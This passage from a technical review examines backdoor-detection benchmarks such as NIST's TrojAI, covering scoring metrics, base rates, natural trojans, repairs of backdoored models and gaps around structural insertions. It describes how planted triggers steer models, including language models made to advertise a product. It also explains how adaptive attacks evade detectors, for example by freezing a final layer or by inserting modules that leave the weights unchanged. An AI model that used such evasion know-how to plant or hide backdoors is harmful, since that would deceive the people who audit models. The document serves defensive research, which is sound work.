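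NIST set aside another 28,235 models, either because they missed its accuracy requirements or because it had more than it needed. In one question-answering round, a backdoored model had to score above 0.75 (out of 1) both on clean questions and at giving the attacker's answer to triggered ones. The rounds therefore contain mostly effective backdoors in accurate models.

### Models with a common starting point

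A tester can train each model from random weights or fine-tune many copies of one public model. Weight analysis is easier on fine-tuned copies. For example, a weight that is 0.500 in the public model might be 0.501 and 0.499 in two clean copies and 0.520 in a backdoored one. Subtracting the original leaves changes of 0.001, −0.001 and 0.020, and the last stands out. In models trained from random weights, the same position might hold 0.5 in one and −1.2 in another, so a change of 0.020 would not stand out.

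Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*. Their simple detector picks the 1,000 weights that individually best separate clean from backdoored models, then fits a logistic regression to them. The detector was more reliable when they subtracted the weights of the models' common original, especially when they also divided each layer's values by their standard deviation.

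TrojAI's testers trained models from random weights when they could, to make the problem harder and more realistic. For object detection and large language models, they had to fine-tune public models instead. Weight analysis that scored well in those rounds may not do as well on a model with no known original. Trigger inversion, by contrast, worked better on models trained from random weights.

Weight analysis can still work on models that start from random weights, though. According to Huster and colleagues, the models in the reinforcement-learning rounds started from random weights, yet weight analysis did well in both rounds listed earlier.

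### From cross-entropy to ROC-AUC

TrojAI's first main metric was cross-entropy. Let p be the detector's score for a model, read as the probability that the model has a backdoor. The cost of that score is

−ln p for a backdoored model, and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one,

and the cross-entropy is the average cost over all models. If a clean model gets a score of 0.9, the cost is 2.3. If it gets 0.999, the cost is 6.9. Both scores give the same wrong verdict, "backdoored", but the second costs three times as much.

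TrojAI set the target for its early rounds at a cross-entropy of 0.345, about half that of a detector that answers 0.5 for every model. If a detector judges 20 models with 99.9% confidence each time and gets 19 right, its cross-entropy is 0.346, so a single mistake makes it miss the target. If its team limits all scores to between 0.1 and 0.9, the same verdicts give 0.215, which meets the target.

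Teams soon learned to do this. In round 11, one team lowered its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 over about 14 submissions, while its ROC-AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. In round 12, a team restricted its detector to two scores, 0 and 0.92, and got the best cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, with a ROC-AUC of 0.958. This cross-entropy and ROC-AUC would result from catching all 60 backdoored models in the test set and wrongly flagging 5 of the 60 clean ones. Another submission from the team used a wider range of scores and had a worse cross-entropy, 0.244, but the best ROC-AUC of the round, 0.992. The switch to ROC-AUC removed the reward for this kind of adjustment.

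### The threshold and the base rate

Two detectors can have the same ROC-AUC, say 0.90, and still perform very differently at the threshold a user picks. Suppose the first scores 90% of backdoored models above every clean model and the other 10% below every clean model. The second scores 10% of clean models above every backdoored model and the other 90% below every backdoored model. With a strict threshold, the first detector catches 90% of backdoored models without a false alarm, while the second catches none until it has flagged 10% of the clean models.

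The usefulness of an alarm also depends on the base rate, the share of models that really have backdoors. In TrojAI this was about one half. It is probably far lower in a public repository, although nobody knows the true figure. If the base rate is π, the true positive rate is T and the false positive rate is F, then the share of alarms that are correct is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

In the smaller of two tests by Yu and colleagues, DFBScanner had a true positive rate of 97.17% and a false positive rate of 0.95%. If 100 of 100,000 models had backdoors, a scanner with these rates would catch about 97 of them and also flag about 949 of the 99,900 clean models. Only about 9% of the 1,046 flagged models would have backdoors.

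The table repeats the calculation for other base rates and for their larger test, in which the two rates were 97.22% and 4.19%.

| Models with a backdoor | Correct alarms, smaller test | Correct alarms, larger test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 72% |
| 1 in 100 | 51% | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.2% |

The 9% figure is very uncertain because it depends on two false alarms among 210 clean models. That count is consistent with an actual false positive rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.4%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the share of correct alarms could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 46%.

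For half of the alarms to be correct at that base rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is that low would require testing it on about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. TrojAI's largest test set had 504 models, 252 of them clean. Its rounds could rank detectors, but they were too small to show whether any detector's false positive rate is low enough to scan a large repository.

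A scan can still be useful if only 9% of its alarms are correct, because it narrows 100,000 models to about 1,000 that someone can examine with a slower method. If a second detector had the same rates and made its mistakes independently, about 91% of the models flagged by both would have backdoors, but detectors often make the same mistakes.

### Natural trojans

A clean network can learn a weakness that works much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier for aerial photographs. If most schools in its training data have a soccer field and most military bases don't, it may learn to associate soccer fields with schools. It will then mislabel a base that has one. An adversary who knew this could disguise a base by building a soccer field on it, without tampering with the model.

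Researchers call such weaknesses natural trojans or natural backdoors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* found that clean models contain natural counterparts of most known kinds of planted backdoor. Their triggers include small image patches, patterns that vary from image to image, and phrases that change the output of a clean sentiment model published online.

*EX-RAY* (2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean training models in TrojAI's second round had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones, and that these caused many false positives. It argues that natural backdoors are inevitable when two classes are similar. For example, a network that separates two similar bird species may rely on a few features, and changing those features can make it classify one species as the other.

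TrojAI's testers took each team's best detector and listed the clean models that at least half of these detectors had misjudged. Over rounds 1 to 12, the list included 126 of 1,730 clean test models, or about 7%. The share was 14% in two rounds and 1% in another. Because detectors share these mistakes, adding a second detector helps less than a calculation that assumes independent errors would suggest.

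In the second round, the list contained only 2 of 72 clean test models (about 3%), far below the 40% in *EX-RAY*. The two figures aren't directly comparable because a model can have a natural backdoor without misleading half of the best detectors, especially after teams had built filters to remove such false alarms.

To see what the listed models had in common, the testers then compared them with 10,000 random selections of clean models. In several rounds, the listed models had been trained on stronger adversarial examples. This is awkward because the testers had made models robust to such examples partly to make clean and backdoored ones easier to tell apart. In round 5, half of the 36 listed models had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. Neither pattern held in every round, and the testers didn't check whether the listed models contained natural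 trojans.

A more direct test used the traffic-sign classifiers of round 11. For each model, clean or backdoored, the testers optimised patches to make it mislabel signs, repeating each search from five random starting points. Large patches worked well on both kinds of model. Patches that covered 5% to 15% of the sign, as the triggers planted in that round did, worked at most 80% of the time, apart from those that reproduced a planted backdoor's behaviour. The planted triggers worked almost always.

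Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses didn't distort the programme's scores. The evidence supports this for round 11, but in that round at least half of the detectors had misjudged only one of 108 clean models. The testers would have learned more by running the same experiment on round 5, where the figure was 36 of 252 clean models.

They also tried to measure natural weaknesses without searching for a patch. They trained a classifier on satellite images from over 200 countries and compared its error rates across conditions such as cloud cover and time of day. For military facilities, the error rate on photographs taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from the rate at other times by 14 standard errors. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because they tried many time windows and reported the largest difference. They did not run a backdoor detector on the classifier,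 so it isn't known whether one would have flagged it.

There is much less evidence for language models. The TrojAI report's chapter "Natural Trojans For Large Language Models" actually studies models with planted backdoors. Its main experiment compared one clean and two backdoored versions of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. Each backdoored version gave more attention to its own trigger word than the other two versions did. The experiment used only five prompts per trigger, and the testers already knew the trigger words, so it provides little evidence about weaknesses that arise by accident.

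Natural trojans make the label "clean" ambiguous. In a benchmark, it means that nobody planted a backdoor. If a detector finds a small patch that reliably controls a clean model, the benchmark counts this as a false positive, but a user worried about attackers would want to know about it. The false alarm rate therefore mixes useless warnings with warnings about real flaws. Whether a model is flawed or sabotaged matters a great deal to someone investigating a supplier, but it may matter much less to someone deciding whether to use the model.

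### New rounds and new settings

The testers also checked whether detectors had learned general signs of a backdoor or just the features of one collection of models. They ran submissions from one image-classification round on all three sets of models. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout models. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and was the first to meet the target. So teams overfit to the training models. In the cases Reese and colleagues show, test scores were not much better than holdout scores, which suggests that repeated submissions had not leaked the test set. This evidence comes from three teams in one round.

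Moving a detector to a different round hurt its performance more. The testers ran each detector from the second, third and fourth rounds on the models from the other two. Detectors that did well in their own round often did poorly on the others. One team's fourth-round detectors also worked well on the second round's models and reasonably on the third's, but another team's strong fourth-round detectors did poorly on both. All three rounds used image classification, so the drop is likely to be larger for models that do a different task.

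Combining detectors helped, at least within a round. On holdout models from round 3, a random forest that used 17 detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.148. Forests limited to a single team's detectors scored about 0.08 to 0.23 worse on average. Different teams' detectors evidently made partly different mistakes, although most of them got certain clean models wrong.

A detector's settings can matter as much as its method. The testers took a detector that uses many small decision trees and has a ROC-AUC of 0.987. They varied one training setting at a time, retraining the detector with each of 128 values and running it on 119 models, for a total of 15,232 verdicts per setting.

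| Setting varied | Wrong verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features each tree may use | 3,135 | 20.6% |
| Learning rate | 1,559 | 10.2% |
| Number of trees | 920 | 6.0% |
| Maximum depth of a tree | 818 | 5.4% |
| Minimum examples needed to split a branch | 212 | 1.4% |
| Minimum examples at the end of a branch | 158 | 1.0% |

For the last two settings, the values that caused errors formed a separate range that a user could avoid, but good and bad learning rates overlapped, so no range was clearly safe. A second detector, from another team, made 1,024 errors when the testers varied either of two settings. This is 8 times 128, which suggests that the detector misjudged the same eight models whatever the value, and that these settings hardly mattered.

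Reese and colleagues describe the 119 models as object detectors, but the attack types they list match those in the PDF-malware round. The numbers are probably for malware classifiers, which are much smaller networks.

A published score measures how well a detector works with settings that its team tuned on similar models. A defender with one clean and one backdoored example can't repeat that tuning. Even TrojAI's larger collections covered few of the possible cases. For one image-classification round, the testers estimated that the features they could vary allowed about 900 million different models, but they had around 300 to analyse.

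### Backdoors that often fail

A backdoor that works only 30% of the time could be enough for an attacker if the trigger can reach a model thousands of times or reach many users. Such a backdoor might also be harder to detect, because it needs fewer poisoned examples and may leave a weaker trace. TrojAI's normal rounds couldn't test this, since NIST had excluded backdoors that often failed.

The testers therefore collected backdoored models that they had left out of the question-answering round requiring a score above 0.75 on triggered inputs. These models had missed that requirement but still did well on clean questions. Most scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered inputs, and none scored above 0.6. The testers then ran every detector that teams had submitted for the round up to March 2024 on these models. For the median submission, ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05, so these detectors didn't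 depend on the backdoor working reliably.

The results for larger language models were less reassuring. The official round required every trigger to work more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0. On a set of 12 models whose triggers all fell short of 95%, the four detectors' results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as random guessing. Twelve models are too few to estimate how much detection usually suffers, but they show that a detector with a perfect score on reliable backdoors can do poorly when triggers work less often.

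### Scoring a repair

In the rounds on removing backdoors, a team's program received a model and returned a repaired version. A good repair stops the backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance, and TrojAI combined the two goals in a score named Fidelity:

Fidelity = (S₀ − S₁)/S₀ × A₁/A₀

S₀ and S₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and A₀ and A₁ are the corresponding accuracies on clean inputs. Suppose a backdoor works on 95% of triggered images in a model with 90% clean accuracy, and a repair lowers these figures to 19% and 81%. The first factor is (95 − 19)/95, or 0.8, and the second is 81/90, or 0.9, so Fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

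A repair that removed the backdoor completely but lowered accuracy to 64.8% would also score 0.72. The two results would suit different users, so the testers also reported attack success and accuracy separately.

For large language models, the testers replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table shows four entries from that round's leaderboard.

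| Entry | Attack success after repair | MMLU after repair | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Fidelity | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Second highest | 59% | 52% | 0.51 |
| NIST's example program | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Lowest attack success | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |

The last entry weakened the backdoors most, but it left the models with an MMLU score of 25%, which is what random guessing gives on questions with four options.

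The first two scores look better than they are. The programs also had to process clean models, without being told which ones were clean. A clean model has no backdoor to remove, so Reese and colleagues set the first factor to 1, and a clean model returned unchanged scores 1.0. The leaderboard figures are consistent with an average over 12 backdoored and 9 clean models. On that basis, a program that returned every model unchanged would score 9/21, or 0.43, which is 0.09 less than the best entry.

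## Do benchmark results apply to structural insertions?

A detection rate describes only the models tested. Most well-known collections contain only backdoors in the weights, so a detector's score on them does not estimate how well it would detect an inserted module. At least one collection does include an inserted module, but Childress and colleagues overlook it in their survey and wrongly state that TrojAI used structural backdoors.

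### What the collections contain

The table groups backdoors by how the attacker adds them. It separates modules attached to a host from architectural backdoors, which are part of the model's own definition. A dash means published descriptions of the collection mention no backdoor of that kind.

| Collection | Data poisoning | Weight edits | Inserted modules | Architectural backdoors | Export-stage branches |
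|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | Yes | Discussed, but not linked to a round | Excluded | Excluded | – |
| TrojanZoo | Yes | – | One attack | – | – |
| BackdoorBench | Yes | Yes | – | A few simple gates | – |
| BackdoorLLM | Yes | Yes | Steering of hidden layers | – | – |
| Odyssey | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Yu and colleagues (2026) | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Tanveer (2026) | – | Yes | – | – | – |

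TrojAI is the largest of these collections, and its backdoors have very different effects. In one object-detection round, a patch on a zebra makes the model miss that zebra but still detect the others in the picture. In a language-model round, a trigger phrase makes the model answer the user's question correctly and then advertise a fictional product. But the testers trained all these behaviours into the weights. Reese and colleagues also describe methods from other research for editing weights directly, but the rounds whose construction they explain used poisoned training.

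TrojanZoo tests eight backdoor attacks, one of which is Tang and colleagues' module, so Childress and colleagues are mistaken in listing it as having no structural attacks. It runs the same detectors on both poisoned networks and networks with an inserted module, a comparison that the larger collections lack, but it covers only one module design.

The entry for BackdoorBench, a collection for comparing defences on standard image datasets, also comes from Childress and colleagues. They say it includes only a few basic gates in single layers. Since they are wrong about TrojanZoo, their description is weak evidence that BackdoorBench tests structural insertions at all.

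BackdoorLLM, a collection for language models, is harder to classify. According to Reese and colleagues, it includes attacks that poison data, poison weights, target step-by-step reasoning or steer a model's hidden states. Childress and colleagues say it has no structural attacks. Both could be correct, because steering is a structural insertion only if the attacker writes it into the model that the user receives, as Briglia and colleagues did. If the attacker applies it from outside while the model runs, a detector can't find it in the delivered file.

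A test's scenario can rule out structural insertions, as it does in *Odyssey*, an older collection of 3,460 clean and backdoored image classifiers trained by Edraki, Karim and colleagues. The triggers are 47 patch patterns and four colour filters. In the scenario, a customer specifies the architecture and a dishonest supplier trains it on poisoned data. A supplier who returned a network with an extra branch would break the specification, so a detector built for this scenario doesn't need to check for one.

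The two 2026 collections in the table also contain no structural insertions, since all their backdoors are in the weights. Tanveer describes the attack as needing no "detachable malicious component".

Briglia and colleagues tested a detector on structural backdoors in 2026, but it checks inputs rather than models, so their results don't show how often it can tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

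### The dispute over TrojAI's Round 15

If Childress and colleagues were right about TrojAI's Round 15, the largest collection would cover structural insertions. They write that the round, which they date to 2024, moved the programme from patch triggers to structural backdoors. They also call it the first public benchmark to distribute ONNX model files with hidden branches and no poisoned weights.

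Other parts of the survey don't fit this account. Its benchmark table rates TrojAI's coverage of structural and compiler backdoors as "minimal", and it lists adding a pilot structural test to TrojAI as a short-term goal. It also mentions Round 14 as a possible future round, a few lines after describing what Round 15 had distributed.

Reese and colleagues, who ran or worked on the programme, list Round 15 as a language-processing round. The only 2023 dataset they list in that category is "nlp-question-answering-aug2023", with 120 models for training and 240 for testing. Its date fits the order of the rounds, since Rounds 14 and 16 used reinforcement learning and the datasets for that task date from July and August 2023. The titles in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023) identify the training set as question answering, and NIST gave the test set a matching title. Majurski (2023),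 in *nlp-question-answering-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*, told participants on 23 August 2023 that the latest question-answering round was open, months before the date that Childress and colleagues give.

The detectors' scores also suggest that the backdoors changed the models' weights. Logistic regression on the individual weights reached a ROC-AUC of 0.97 in Round 15. It should have scored about 0.5 if the weights had been clean and the backdoors had been in hidden branches.

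The survey is almost certainly wrong about Round 15, which tested backdoors trained into question-answering models. A high score in that round is good evidence that a detector can find such backdoors, but it is no evidence that the detector can find an added branch.

### What the gap does to a detection rate

Yu and colleagues report that DFBScanner catches 97.17% of backdoored models. This figure is its recall, another name for the true positive rate. It applies to a population in which every backdoor is in the weights. In a mixed population, let s be the share of backdoors that are structural, let R₁ be the detector's recall on backdoors in the weights, and let R₂ be its recall on structural ones. The overall recall is

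R = (1 − s)·R₁ + s·R₂

If a tenth of real backdoors are structural and the detector misses all of them, R is 0.9 × 97.17%, or about 87.5%. The share of backdoors the detector misses more than quadruples, from 2.8% to 12.5%.

The tenth is an assumption made for illustration. Nobody knows the real share, so the table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Assumed structural share | Overall recall | Missed per 1,000 backdoored models |
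|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.2% | 28 |
| 5% | 92.3% | 77 |
| 10% | 87.5% | 125 |
| 25% | 72.9% | 271 |
| 50% | 48.6% | 514 |

The detector's design implies that the other assumption, that it misses every structural backdoor, is nearly correct for a module like that of Tang and colleagues. The module leaves the host's last layer unchanged, so DFBScanner should flag an infected host about as often as a clean one. With a false positive rate of 0.95%, these detections would add about a tenth of a percentage point to the overall recall. DFBScanner could detect other structural insertions slightly more or less often, since a backdoor that is present while the host trains might affect the last layer.

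ROC-AUC makes the gap look smaller. If a detector can't distinguish the structural tenth of the backdoored models from clean models, its ROC-AUC on that tenth is 0.5. If it ranks every other backdoored model above every clean one, its overall ROC-AUC is still 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which most readers would consider excellent.

The structural share will also probably change over time. If repositories began to scan every model's weights, attackers would have a reason to switch to insertions that leave the weights unchanged. Recall could then fall from year to year even if the detector stayed the same.

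### Judging the detector or judging the delivery

It may seem unfair to lower a weight detector's score for missing inserted modules, since it was never meant to find them. Its developers can already predict this result from its design, so including modules in the test would teach them little. The size of the drop would also depend on how many modules the tester happened to include. On this view, researchers should test a detector of trained-in backdoors only on those backdoors and check the network's structure separately. TrojAI in effect did this when it left buyers to look for architectural backdoors by inspecting the network definition.

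This is a sensible way to compare detectors, provided the published figure is reported with its scope. Yu and colleagues call DFBScanner's approach "attack-agnostic" and propose it for auditing model-sharing platforms. In their scenario, the attacker poisons the data or manipulates the training, then uploads the finished model. But someone who uploads a whole model can also change its architecture, so the tool would face a wider range of attacks on such a platform than it was tested against.

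A buyer instead wants to know whether anything in the delivered package is unsafe. For the buyer, a weight scan and a structure check form one procedure, whose false alarms matter as much as its recall. Suppose that a structure check finds 80% of structural insertions and flags 5% of clean models, and that its mistakes are independent of DFBScanner's. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured such a check on a suitable collection. If a tenth of backdoors were structural, adding the structure check to DFBScanner would raise recall from 87.5% to about 95.6% and the false positive rate from 0.95% to about 5.9%. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, the share of alarms that were correct would fall from about 8% to under 2%.

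Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on who uses the detector. A hospital choosing one model can investigate an alarm, but a repository with a million models may not be able to investigate 59,000 alarms.

If benchmarks reported results separately for each type of insertion, developers could compare detectors on the backdoors they were built for, and buyers could combine the rates using their own estimate of how common each type is. Nobody can recover the separate rates from a single average. Testers would still have to evaluate the two checks together, because their mistakes may not be independent. For example, both could easily flag the same unusual but harmless model.

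### What a sound test would need

Published tests already meet some of the requirements for a fair trial, though mostly for backdoors in the weights.

| Requirement | Tests that meet it at least partly |
|---|---|
| A stated threat model and artefact | TrojAI, Edraki and colleagues, Yu and colleagues |
| Results for each type of insertion | TrojanZoo; Yu and colleagues, who report bit-flips separately |
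| Unusual but legitimate architectures as clean controls | Küchler and colleagues, who scanned public files without known labels |
| Attack families held out of development | Yu and colleagues; Edraki and colleagues, for new triggers |
| Adaptive attacks | Yu and colleagues; the tests of STRIP and SentiNet |
| Separate credit for finding the module and recovering the trigger | TrojanZoo, for the trigger only |

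The artefact is whatever the defender receives, such as source code, an exported graph or machine code. A test has to specify it because a branch added during export is missing from the source code. Childress and colleagues suggest that a benchmark should also recompile each model with several sets of optimisations and reward detectors whose verdicts stay the same. They would also test whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning for a new task. The threat model should also state whether the defender has a trusted reference.

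TrojAI's results show why averages over different kinds of backdoor can mislead, even when all of them are in the weights. Some triggers in Round 11 were filters that changed the colours of the whole image. The testers analysed 96 of the better detectors from that round and found that accuracy was more than 20% lower on backdoored models without any such filter. The round's overall score therefore depended partly on how many filters the testers included.

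Clean controls matter most for detectors that examine a network's structure. On a test that contains only standard networks and networks with an extra branch, a tool that flags everything unfamiliar would score well. TrojAI mostly used the typical designs for each task, and accuracy could vary even among these. In Round 11, one team's detectors correctly classified 95% of the models built on ResNet-50, but only 67% of those built on MobileNetV2, a more compact design. In several other rounds, the choice of design hardly affected accuracy.

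Real repositories could supply harder controls. To reflect live threats, Childress and colleagues propose a test track that draws on files flagged by Protect AI's scanner and on the 269 models in which Küchler and colleagues found data mixing between users. But nobody has confirmed a backdoor in any of these files. If a benchmark labelled them as backdoored, developers would learn to detect the quirks of export software. Once someone independent had confirmed that the files were harmless, they would make excellent clean controls.

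Testers could also build decoys, which would be clean models with an extra branch that does something harmless, such as recording the range of its inputs. A detector that flags both the decoy and the backdoored model has detected the extra structure without determining what it does. TrojAI's testers did something similar with triggers. They put trigger patches on images of classes that the backdoor wasn't meant to affect, so that the model had to learn the intended rule instead of reacting to any patch.

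A test should also count the files that a detector can't process. TrojAI's testers found that older image detectors couldn't load the Round 11 models after a software upgrade. Their accuracy analysis also excluded any detector that had processed half or fewer of a round's models. That was reasonable for studying what makes detection difficult, but it would make a tool meant for unfamiliar structures look better than it is. Suppose a detector can read 40 of 100 backdoored files and catches 38 of them. Its recall is 95% on the files it read, but 38% on all 100 files the buyer received.

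Holding out whole families of attack is a stricter requirement than keeping the test models secret. TrojAI kept its test models secret, but their backdoors came from the same process as the published ones. A benchmark for structural insertions could let developers build their detectors using side modules that join the host at its output, then test those detectors on gated changes to a hidden layer. The results would show whether a detector recognises structural insertions in general or only one design.

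Adaptive attacks need the same separation. Yu and colleagues tested one by freezing the final layer, and DFBScanner's detection rate fell sharply. While building a round on Android malware, TrojAI's testers ran existing detectors on their candidate backdoors. The best detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one type of attack. This kind of test finds attacks that happen to be difficult for current detectors, whereas an adaptive attacker would design one for a particular detector. Against a graph scanner, the attacker could build the backdoor entirely from operations that are common in clean networks, as Langford and colleagues did.

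The last requirement concerns what counts as success. Detectors in TrojAI had to output a single probability that a model had a backdoor, which is enough for a buyer deciding whether to accept the model. An investigator also needs to know where the module is and what triggers it, and finding one may not reveal the other. For example, a defender might find the signature checker of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues without being able to trigger it, or identify a trigger word with the monitor of Briglia and colleagues without learning which operations respond to it.

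Childress and colleagues propose that benchmark models come with labels for the operations that the attacker added. Testers could then directly score how well a tool locates the module. Suppose an attacker added four of a graph's 200 operations, and a tool flags six operations, including three of those four. The tool has found 75% of the inserted operations, but half of the operations it flagged are not part of the insertion. A model-level score would show only that the tool classified the model correctly.

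Labels would also help when an attacker adds several branches. A tool might find one, delete it and report success while another branch still worked. Childress and colleagues advise defenders to measure the attack success rate again after each deletion, and to keep looking if it remains at, say, 40%. This requires a known trigger, which a benchmark can supply but a downloaded model does not.
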